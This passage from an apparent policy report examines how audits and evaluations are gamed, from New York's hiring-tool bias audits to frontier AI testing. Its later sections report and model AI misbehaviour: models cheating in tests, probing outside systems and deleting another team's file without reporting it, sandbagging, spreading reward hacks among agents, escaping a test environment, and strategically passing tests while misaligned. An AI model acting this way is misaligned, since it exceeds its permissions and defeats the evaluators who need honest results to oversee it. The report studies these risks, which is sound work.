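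The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose an employer gives 40 per cent of the weight to a software score and 30 per cent each to a CV review and an interview. That employer needs an audit, but could avoid it by changing the weights, which nobody outside the company can see, to 30, 35 and 35 per cent. The software would be the same and might reject nearly the same people.

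In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers were complying. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job applicant might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the students had missed. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

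The students found no audit for 95 per cent of the employers, but that doesn't show that all of these employers broke the law. An employer may have had no automated tool, or one that the law didn't cover. It may not have heard of the law, or may still have been looking for an auditor. It may have posted the audit where the students couldn't find it, or had an audit done and kept it private. Wright and colleagues used the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others should have.

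Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Another had published an audit with a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool. Some of these employers may have arranged their hiring to stay outside the law, just as American agencies can keep a rule's estimated cost below $100m. But researchers couldn't tell them apart from employers that honestly give more weight to interviews. The study also drew on employers that recruit Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or fast-food chains.

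### What the audits measured

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) assembled a larger collection of audits from employers that did comply. They spent more than a year looking for every audit posted between July 2023 and early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports.

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of these audits. This is compatible with the earlier study, in which only nine of 386 published ratios were that low. Those 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 each. If each ratio had a 2.3 per cent chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about half of the reports would contain at least one. The ratios aren't really independent, and the two studies counted audits differently, so this is only a rough comparison. One low ratio isn't good evidence that a tool is biased, because groups with few applicants can have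 low ratios by chance, and an audit with 30 ratios is more likely to include one.

High ratios can be just as misleading. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has s selected applicants out of n, and x further applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate lies between

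s ÷ (n + x) and (s + x) ÷ (n + x).

If a tool selects 45 of 100 known Hispanic applicants and half of the most selected group, the ratio of the two selection rates is 0.9. If another 50 applicants of unknown ethnicity were also Hispanic and the tool selected them all, the ratio would be almost 1.3. If it rejected them all, the Hispanic selection rate would be 30 per cent and the ratio 0.6. On this extreme assumption, 70 per cent of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. When the researchers spread the unknown applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure was 28 per cent.

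The city lets auditors use test data instead of data from real applicants when an employer has too little of its own. Auditors did this in 16 per cent of the reports, and in some of those they had a computer generate random scores. Random scores give every group about the same average, so the ratios will be close to 1 however biased the tool is, and applicants can't learn anything about its bias from the audit.

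The city also lets employers pool their data with other employers that use the same tool, even for different jobs. JetBlue, Pfizer, Citizens and Burlington appear to have published some results from the same analyses of tools made by the vendor HireVue. A reader usually can't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit.

Pooling can hide discrimination even when every figure is correct. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black applicants apply for each of two jobs. For one job the tool selects 60 white and 42 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.7. For the other it selects 50 white and 58 Black applicants. Across both jobs it selects 55 per cent of white applicants and 50 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.91.

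*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows that pooled results can hide disparities in individual positions. The paper analyses about 4 million applications that the vendor pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Overall, the software recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But among individual positions with enough data, 10.6 per cent had ratios for Black applicants that were below 0.8 and too low to be chance. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions with such a disparity. Only 40 per cent of applicants had stated their race, so the exact shares are uncertain. The records also end before the city's audit requirement began, so nobody was pooling them to comply with it.

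Audits can also miss disparities that arise partway through hiring. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examines Barcelona's public employment agency, where women were 51.5 per cent of registrants and 49.8 per cent of hires. Assuming the rest were men, the overall impact ratio was 0.93. But in the agency's shortlists for jobs with mid-range salaries, the ratio was 0.79. A single comparison of the first and last stages, like the one New York requires, would have missed this disparity.

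Most of these weaknesses don't require any gaming. Auditors could use pooled data, and random scores apparently went unchallenged, because the city's rules were loose. Some omissions did break the rules, such as leaving out the date when an employer first used a tool, which Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find in 86 per cent of the audits. These omissions are more likely to be careless than strategic, since leaving out the date doesn't make a tool look fairer.

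### Audits that employers kept to themselves

The better evidence of gaming comes from audits that employers paid for but didn't publish. In interviews for a companion study to *Null Compliance*, several auditors said they had clients who had done this even though the law covered the tools they used. People in the industry also said many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8. Wright and colleagues knew of one employer that had taken down an audit with low ratios for two groups. The employer didn't answer when they asked why, and it may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the tool.

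Employers have a clear motive to withhold audits, because a published audit can help a rejected applicant sue. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year if it counts one violation a day. If an employer expects publishing a bad audit to cost it $200,000 in legal claims, withholding the audit is cheaper on average when the chance of a full year's fine is below about 37 per cent. This is the audit condition from the theory of shading, applied to withholding a result instead of misreporting it.

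Even so, it's hard to say how common withholding was, because researchers don't know how many audits employers commissioned and so can't compare the published ones with the rest. The auditors' accounts are second-hand and include no count, and auditors may have an interest in describing the market as full of biased tools. More than half of the published audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so many employers were evidently willing to post imperfect results.

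### How the city enforced the law

An employer that withheld an audit had little reason to expect a fine. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but job applicants seldom know what software rejected them or how much weight the employer gave it. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 per cent of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department.

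The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way employers had posted the results. The Comptroller found that city officials had neither used their workbook for such checks nor asked the city's technology office for help, though both were available. Nobody had fully investigated the potential violations, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases.

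The 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. An employer that had posted a flawed audit might therefore be checked, while one that had posted nothing would not be on the list. This gives employers a reason not to post audits, whether or not the city intended it.

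Wright and colleagues had thought that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, much of what looked like a flaw in the law was a choice about enforcement. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without complaints or to study why it received so few complaints. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so would benefit from stricter enforcement.

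The department has since become more aggressive in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Any effect on bias audits would be too recent to appear in the studies so far. If published audits rise sharply while employers use much the same software, that will suggest many employers had knowingly avoided the duty or had not taken it seriously.

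### Frontier developers and their own rules

The laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, have a different weakness. SB 53 requires each developer to follow a framework that it writes itself. It is much easier to break a promise to run a particular test before every release than a promise to do "appropriate" testing, so the law gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

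An early dispute was about this kind of wording. Fortune reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI said that it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. The accusation doesn't establish a violation. But if a company can wait until after a release to decide what its own rule meant, the rule does little to constrain it.

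Developers can also change their own rules. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. SB 53 allows such changes if the developer publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. A revision can honestly correct a rule that proved unworkable, but it would look more like gaming if it came just before the release of a model that would have failed the old rule. The dated versions the law requires should make this easier to check.

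The timing of reports has been another problem. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental" in March 2025 and published its model card, a short report on the model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. Such reports were voluntary then. SB 53 now requires one by the time a developer deploys a new frontier model, but it doesn't count access given mainly for evaluation as deployment, so a developer could argue that an experimental release is exempt.

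Outside assessments don't yet fill the gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most of them relied on public information, which rarely shows the exact conditions of a test or whether the developer softened or withheld bad findings. When developers give outsiders access to confidential material, they usually do so under private contracts and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. This influence gives developers an opportunity to game the assessments, but the paper doesn't count how often they have used it. Several of its authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they know the practice well but also have an interest in the stronger audits they propose.

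These laws are too new to show whether mandatory testing makes developers more candid or their models safer. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, the Commission has had its powers over general-purpose models for four months, and the RAISE Act does not yet apply.

### Publishing the best of several tests

Voluntary testing has produced clearer evidence of selective reporting. On the website LMArena, users ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer, and the votes determine the models' ranking on a public leaderboard. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large developers had been able to test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they chose. Meta tested 27 versions in the months before it released Llama 4.

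This raises scores even if all the versions are equally good. If chance moves each score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top score among ten equally good versions will be about 15 points too high on average, and the top score among 27 about 20 points too high. The same selection effect makes the lowest of several honest cost estimates for a tram too low. Here, though, the developer does the selecting rather than the government, and readers don't know how many scores it left out.

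Trying several versions isn't necessarily gaming. If the versions really differ, testing helps the developer find the best one, and users benefit when it releases that version. Meta, however, entered a version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation and differed from the one it released to the public. The tuned version reached second place on LMArena in April 2025, and the public version came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

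LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy as it expected, and tightened its rules. After *The Leaderboard Illusion* came out later that month, LMArena disputed parts of the analysis and defended private testing, saying that it published scores only for models that developers had released. This stops a developer from advertising one model with another's score, but the developer can still benefit from picking a lucky score unless the published score also includes votes collected after that choice. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended that LMArena limit the number of private versions and stop developers from withdrawing scores.

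Local Law 144 has a similar loophole because it requires employers to publish only their most recent audit. An employer that dislikes a result can commission another audit using different data and post that one instead. Gerchick and colleagues found no proof that anyone had done this, but they found employers and auditors posting new audits at the same web address as the old ones, which left the earlier results available only to people who had saved a copy.

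## Simulations and experiments on gaming AI evaluations

Researchers can also simulate companies that try to get round the AI testing laws. Burnat and Davidson modelled a company that reports on its AI system every six months for six years, much as the EU's monitoring duty might require. Each of the 12 reports gives one figure between 0 and 1, such as the share of job applications that a hiring system assesses correctly. The true figure drifts slightly at random between reports. The company decides what figure to report and whether to base it on 1,000 cases or only 100.

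An auditor checks some of the reports and raises an alarm if

|r − m| > 1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) ÷ n),

where r is the reported figure, m the true one and n the number of cases behind the report. The right-hand side allows for chance errors, which are larger in small samples. For a reported figure of 0.5, it is 0.03 with 1,000 cases and 0.10 with 100. A company that uses fewer cases can therefore exaggerate more without setting off the alarm.

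### Five ways to misreport

The company's strategies exploit its freedom over the timing, definition and coverage of its reports. It can report the figure from a year earlier, add 0.05 to every figure, or measure performance in five defensible ways and report the highest result. Whenever performance is poor, it can add 0.05 and cut the sample to 100 cases. It can also add 0.05 only to reports it knows the auditor won't check.

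Burnat and Davidson ran each strategy 30 times against each of five audit policies. The table shows when the auditor first raised the alarm against three of the strategies.

| Reports that the auditor checks | Company adds 0.05 to every report | Company adds 0.05 and cuts the sample | Company adds 0.05 only to unchecked reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sixth only | 6th report | Never | Never |
| Every third | 3rd report | Never | Never |
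| Four random ones, announced in advance | 2nd or 3rd report on average | Never | Never |
| Every third, with an alarm for samples below 500 | 3rd report | 3rd report | Never |
| The fifth and ninth, and all later ones after a suspicious gap | 5th report | Never | Never |

A minimum sample size exposed the company that used small samples to avoid detection, but it would also flag an honest company that had only 100 cases to report. No policy worked against a company that knew the schedule. When Burnat and Davidson kept a random schedule secret and made the company guess it, the auditor caught the company in all 30 runs. A company that guesses four dates out of 12 has a one in 495 chance of getting all four right.

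Reporting old figures gained the company nothing on average, because performance in the simulation was as likely to improve as to get worse. Choosing the best of five measurements exaggerated performance by about 0.045, and an auditor who checked every third report usually noticed at the first check. Over four checks, an honest company had a 17 to 20 per cent chance of setting off at least one false alarm. A stricter threshold cut that to at most 6.5 per cent, but the auditor then took about nine months longer on average to catch the company that chose its best measurement.

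Much of this follows from the set-up. Burnat and Davidson chose an exaggeration of 0.05 because it lies between the two alarm thresholds of 0.03 and 0.10. If the company could cut its sample only to 500 cases, the threshold would be 0.044 and the alarm would go off even without a minimum sample size. The simulated auditor also learns the exact true figure at every check, which real auditors seldom can. Since the simulation includes no profits or fines, it can't show which strategy a company would choose, or whether it would misreport at all. It does show that more frequent checks don't help against small samples, and that secret check dates help only against a company that would otherwise behave well just on announced dates, as some European banks seem to have done before 31 December.

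### Keeping tests private

Companies can also prepare for a test by studying its published questions, so some evaluators use holdout tests, which they keep private. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates how a whole market might respond to such tests. Six developers compete for 51 groups of users over 40 simulated months. Language models play the developers, a regulator and several investors, while the users and the media follow fixed rules. In another version, everyone follows fixed rules.

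Each developer's AI model has six skills: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and the ability to act as an agent. A test score is a weighted average of these skills, plus a little random error. User satisfaction is also a weighted average, but its weights reflect what users need. Developers can't see a test's exact weights, but they learn from their scores which skills it rewards and invest accordingly. Together, the tests give more weight to reasoning and coding than users do, so a developer that focuses on raising its scores neglects some of what users want.

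Dave and colleagues measured the gap between each test score and the satisfaction of the users whose needs best matched that test. The largest gaps shrank as more of the tests became private. When all 13 tests went from public to private, the gap shrank on ten of them. It widened in all ten runs on the other three, which covered following instructions, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

The gaps moved in different directions because a private test in this simulation also weights the skills differently from its public version. Suppose a model scores 0.8 on reasoning and 0.6 on knowledge. On a public medical test weighted 65 per cent towards knowledge and 35 per cent towards reasoning, it scores 0.67. If the private version weights the two equally, the score rises to 0.70, although the model is no better at medicine and doctors are no happier with it. On a test that mainly measures reasoning,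 switching to equal weights lowers the score and can bring it closer to users' experience.

This difference in weights explains nearly all of the result. In the version with fixed rules, rescoring the same models with the private weights accounted for 93 to 96 per cent of the change in the gaps, so the developers' response to secrecy contributed little. When Dave and colleagues gave the private tests the same weights as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared, and each gap widened in 40 to 70 per cent of runs.

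The results also depend on the choice of tests and users. When the first tests on the market included one of specialist knowledge, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the runs with fixed rules. When Dave and colleagues counted only the users who cared most about safety, the gaps on four of the 13 tests changed from shrinking to widening or the reverse.

The simulation doesn't show that secrecy is useless. Its tests have weights but no questions, so developers can't memorise the answers, and preventing memorisation is the main purpose of a holdout test. Dave and colleagues represented memorisation only indirectly, as one possible reason why public and private weights might differ. But the simulation does illustrate a problem with interpreting holdout tests. If a private test measures a different mix of skills from the public one, neither a lower score nor an equal score on it proves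 whether a developer trained for the public test.

### Evaluators who sell to developers

Dave and colleagues also compared markets with and without a conflict of interest in two pairs of runs. In the markets with the conflict, the evaluator sells developers extra attempts at its tests, up to ten at a time, and gives paying developers early information about new tests. The conflict widened the average gap between scores and satisfaction by 0.011 in one pair and 0.008 in the other. Typical scores were about 0.7. One developer gained about 8 percentage points of market share while spending a smaller part of its budget on safety.

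The wider gap is almost built into the simulation, because extra attempts raise the best score by chance, as they can on LMArena. Dave and colleagues also set the value of early information high enough for its effect to stand out from random variation. The effect on competition is unclear. The market became less concentrated in both pairs of runs, but in 30 runs with fixed rules it became slightly more concentrated, by an amount that chance could explain.

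### When the tested system can respond

An AI system may behave differently when someone tests it, unlike a bridge whose cost is being estimated or a loan in a stress test. It doesn't need human desires to do this. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, recall Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. People had planned that deception. But in an experiment with simulated organisms, researchers tried to keep reproduction slow by checking it during certain periods, and the organisms evolved to reproduce quickly at all other times.

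Kovařík and colleagues used a simple game to analyse the problem. An evaluator tests one copy of an AI and, if it behaves well, releases another copy for real use. The AI may be misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend. In the game, a misaligned AI prefers to do something harmful once people are using it.

| Outcome | Evaluator's payoff | Misaligned AI's payoff |
|---|---|---|
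| The evaluator doesn't release the AI | 0 | 0 |
| The evaluator releases it and it behaves well | 1 | Less than 1 |
| The evaluator releases it and it causes harm | −1 | 1 |

They applied this to a coding assistant that might deliberately write insecure programs. The company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the assistant is misaligned. It runs 1,000 tests, releases the assistant only if every program is secure, and expects customers to use it 10,000 times.

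If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code 1 per cent of the time, whether or not it was being tested, it would pass all the tests only about once in 23,000 attempts, so a pass would be almost conclusive evidence that an assistant was not misaligned in this way. If the assistant could always recognise a test and wrote secure code whenever it did, it would pass every time, and the company would learn nothing from the result.

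The result is less obvious if the assistant can't tell tests from real use. It then has to choose a single probability p of writing insecure code in either setting. If it gains nothing from writing secure code, it does best to maximise

(1 − p)^1,000 × 10,000p,

which is its chance of passing multiplied by the number of insecure programs it would go on to write. The best p is 1 in 1,001. The assistant then has a 37 per cent chance of passing and, if it passes, writes about ten insecure programs. A pass should lower the company's estimate that the assistant is misaligned from 50 to 27 per cent. With 10,000 tests instead of 1,000, the number of insecure programs would fall to about one, but the chance of passing would still be 37 per cent, because the assistant would misbehave less often.

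These numbers are very sensitive to the payoffs. If a secure program were worth even 1 per cent as much to the assistant as an insecure one, it would do best never to write insecure code, because release would be worth too much to risk. If it disliked writing secure programs as much as it liked writing insecure ones, it would misbehave about half the time and almost certainly fail. Nobody knows the payoffs of a real AI system, or whether it has any that are stable across situations.

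The result also depends on tests looking exactly like real use. Suppose 1 per cent of real uses contain something that could never appear in a test. An assistant that misbehaved only in those cases would pass any number of tests and then write about 100 insecure programs. Tests also fail against harm that the evaluator can't recognise. Kovařík and colleagues warned against confusing results about the model with results about the world, for instance by concluding that a large enough test could make any AI safe.

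### How often models cheat

Much of the research measuring how AI models behave in tests concerns cheating, often called reward hacking, where a model reaches its goal by a shortcut that the task did not allow. Cheating here doesn't imply an intention to deceive, and it is different from pretending to be safe.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined tests in which models had to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system. Models were allowed to attack only certain targets. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model attempted to cheat in some runs, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking a system outside the test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of models as five. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or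 less, which AISI took as a sign that training methods matter as well as ability.

In one test, a mistake by AISI made the task impossible. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's testing systems. This did no damage but set off a security alert.

Asking the models afterwards did not reliably reveal what they had done. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention it in their reasoning while working. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

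The latest comparison covers 20 models. The security company Gray Swan launched it on 1 December 2026 and keeps the test questions private so that they don't enter training data. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each model worked through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

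Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) give these rates, averaged over the 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
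| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The differences are too large to be explained by a few unlucky runs. Cheating is also not a fixed property of advanced AI, since rates range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent even among models from the same developer. But a low rate in one set of tests may not carry over to another. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than its predecessors. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. OpenAI may have improved the model between versions, or the two evaluations may measure different kinds of behaviour.

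Measured rates also depend on how well researchers can detect cheating. AISI used a language model to review what each tested model had done, and regards its counts as minimums because the reviewer may have missed some attempts. The American standards agency NIST had people confirm every successful cheat that its review tool found, but acknowledges that the tool may have missed others. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, planted known shortcuts in programming tasks so that software could automatically record when a model used one. This makes counts of the planted shortcuts more reliable, though a model may still find others.

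### Agents that learn from each other

An agent that behaves well alone may behave badly in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94 per cent cheated.

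Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading, as 34 per cent of the agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. Agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem, with 70 per cent doing so, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. Tests may therefore understate how often agents will cheat if developers test them separately but customers use them in teams.

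Agents have also cheated together outside such experiments. InternetUA reported that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

### Recognising a test

Cheating leaves traces in files and commands, but a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it. The clearest evidence of this recognition comes from cases where the model mentions it. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, during a biology test under instructions that a high score would prevent its release. The model planned to give some wrong answers, then decided that this was probably a test of its ethics and answered correctly.

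This example also shows that gaming a test can mean deliberately scoring low, which evaluators call sandbagging. Inflated scores help a developer advertise a model, but in a test for dangerous knowledge a low score is the reassuring result. Although a high score in such a test proves that the model has the ability, a low score may mean either that it lacks the ability or that it is sandbagging.

A model that recognises tests could also look safer than it is. In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on more than 1,000 scenarios designed to reveal deception, cheating and similar behaviour. They detected such behaviour in 14 per cent of cases for the best model and 73 per cent for the worst. Newer generations did much better, and Kumarage and colleagues thought this might be partly because those models had learned to recognise tests.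 This is a possible explanation, not a measured result. The newer models may simply be safer, and their answers alone wouldn't show which explanation is right.

### From models to companies

A company under an evaluation mandate has lawyers, competitors, shareholders and employees who may report misconduct. The simulations leave most of these out. In Burnat and Davidson's simulation, the company loses nothing if the auditor catches it. In Dave and colleagues' market, a regulator can audit and penalise developers, but there are no whistleblowers, and developers can't secretly train on selected public tests. The language models that play the developers also received neutral descriptions of the private tests, with no instruction to exploit them. A real company might hire people to exploit the tests, or might decide that the risk to its reputation was too great.

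Laboratory measurements have a different limitation, because they describe how models behave, not how their developers do. A model can cheat despite its developer's efforts to prevent it, and a company can misreport the results of a model that never cheats. Gray Swan's figures also come from tests without legal consequences. If a law penalised developers for high cheating rates, some would train their models to cheat less in general. Others might train them mainly on scenarios like those in the test, which could lower the measured rate much more than the rate in ordinary use. Researchers found signs of similar behaviour in European banks' loss models only by comparing two real tests.

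## Design features that limit gaming, and their use in AI mandates

A developer that picks the test, hires the tester and decides what to publish can game an evaluation at each of those steps. Older procedures offer several ways to make this harder, and two proposals from 2026 would apply many of them to AI. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to inspect frontier developers at one of four levels of assurance. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but could rule out any significant deception by the company at the highest. They recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, for all frontier developers, and the second level soon for the leading ones, but they concede that nobody can yet carry out the third or fourth.

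*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a licence instead. Each use of an AI system would need a digital certificate that regulators could revoke.

### An independent estimate

Sponsors have little to gain from biasing an estimate if officials rely on someone else's. Norway began doing this in 2000, after a government study found that 8 of 11 large public projects had overrun. *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns* (Odeck, Welde and Volden, 2015) describes the scheme. When it began, outside consultants had to examine any state project estimated at 500m kroner (about €60m) or more before parliament voted on it. Oil investments and state-owned companies were exempt. The finance ministry chooses the consultants by competition and excludes firms that have already worked on the project. The consultants review the agency's base estimate,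 make their own estimate and recommend a budget.

Parliament normally approves slightly less than the P85 figure, which should be enough 85 per cent of the time. The agency receives only about the P50 figure, which should be enough half the time, and needs the ministry's consent to spend more. If the P50 figure is 1,000m kroner and the P85 figure is 1,200m, the agency has to manage with about 1,000m, which gives it less opportunity to spend an allowance it doesn't need.

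Odeck and colleagues compared 18 large road projects from before the scheme with 22 from after it. On average, final costs went from 13 per cent above the P85 figure to 11 per cent below it, and the share of projects that exceeded it fell from 72 to 27 per cent. Road projects under 100m kroner, which the scheme didn't cover, showed no improvement, so a general improvement in road building is a less likely explanation. However, projects between 100m and 500m kroner seem to have improved too, perhaps because agencies applied the same habits to them.

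The record across government is similar. *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* (2022) found overruns in about 25 per cent of 96 Norwegian projects. That is somewhat more than the 15 per cent expected with P85 budgets, but parliament usually sets budgets a little below P85.

*Governance regimes for large transport infrastructure investment projects*, which compares Norway with Sweden, attributes some of the improvement to larger budgets. Odeck and colleagues went further and concluded that road agencies had begun to inflate their estimates to avoid overruns. Final costs were 11 per cent below the agencies' estimates but only 3 per cent below the consultants'. But most projects should cost less than their P85 estimate. Given how much the results varied, final costs should have been about 18 per cent below an accurate P85 estimate on average.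 If both sets of estimates were P85 estimates, as the paper's definitions imply, the agencies were not inflating theirs and the consultants' were too low.

The scheme's main weakness is that the cost check comes late. Welde, Odeck and Saxebol found that estimates for Norwegian roads grew by 30 to 50 per cent on average during early planning, while overruns after approval were negligible. Since 2005, consultants have also had to review the choice of project earlier, but politicians in both Norway and Sweden can still bypass the checks for projects they favour.

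### Norway compared with Denmark

Denmark also uses outside reviewers, but for roads and railways it adds fixed percentages to estimates instead of calculating each project's P85. *PROGRAM DENMARK* (Svejvig, 2025) presents draft figures for both countries. The Danish figures cover projects under Denmark's current budgeting rules.

| Type of project | Norway: number and average result | Denmark: number and average result |
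|---|---|---|
| Large IT projects | 13, 2% over budget | 6, 80% over budget |
| Roads | 9, 4.5% under budget | 10, 42% under budget |
| Railways | 9, 5.4% under budget | 12, 24% under budget |

Norway's IT projects overran by less on average than Denmark's, but one Danish project overran by 402 per cent, and without it the Danish average would be about 16 per cent. Norway's IT projects also finished 29 months late on average, about as late as Denmark's. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict this, because the Norwegian scheme concentrates on cost.

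Svejvig counted the road and rail figures as a success for Denmark, but a road that costs 58m kroner against a budget of 100m ties up 42m that parliament could have used elsewhere. A fixed reserve of 30 per cent, the standard rate at the final stage, can't explain the whole gap, because without it the estimate would still have been 77m, a third more than the road cost. Prices may have fallen, the projects may have shrunk, or the agencies may have padded their base estimates.

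For AI, an independent estimate means that an outside evaluator runs its own tests, much as European bank supervisors run rival models. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures and give them access to the model's internals, training records and staff. Saparning's scheme relies more on documents, such as model cards and reports of adversarial testing. It would store a cryptographic fingerprint of each document, which proves that the document hasn't changed since, but not that it was true originally.

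Independent testing is more expensive, because the evaluator needs computing power and time to learn how to get the best performance from an unfamiliar model. The developer can still game it by granting access late or supplying a weaker version.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

The best evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the most polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. Auditors could lose their licence for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, when measuring a typical textile plant's pollution properly cost about $800, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

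Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test an alternative at 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half of the plants for the new system and left the others to hire auditors as before. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
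- A central fund paid each auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

The researchers also had engineers repeat readings at plants under the old system without warning the auditors. In the figures for airborne particles, readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit count as just complying.

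| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings that just comply | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings that just comply | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the particle limit, while the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as compliant. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

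The plants also polluted less. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28 per cent fall, mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. Capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings shrinks the estimate by nearly half, but Duflo and colleagues thought those readings were genuine because the same plants had long records of violations.

The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They thought the parts depended on each other, because higher pay without checks would just enrich the auditors, and checks would have less effect if plants could still choose lenient auditors.

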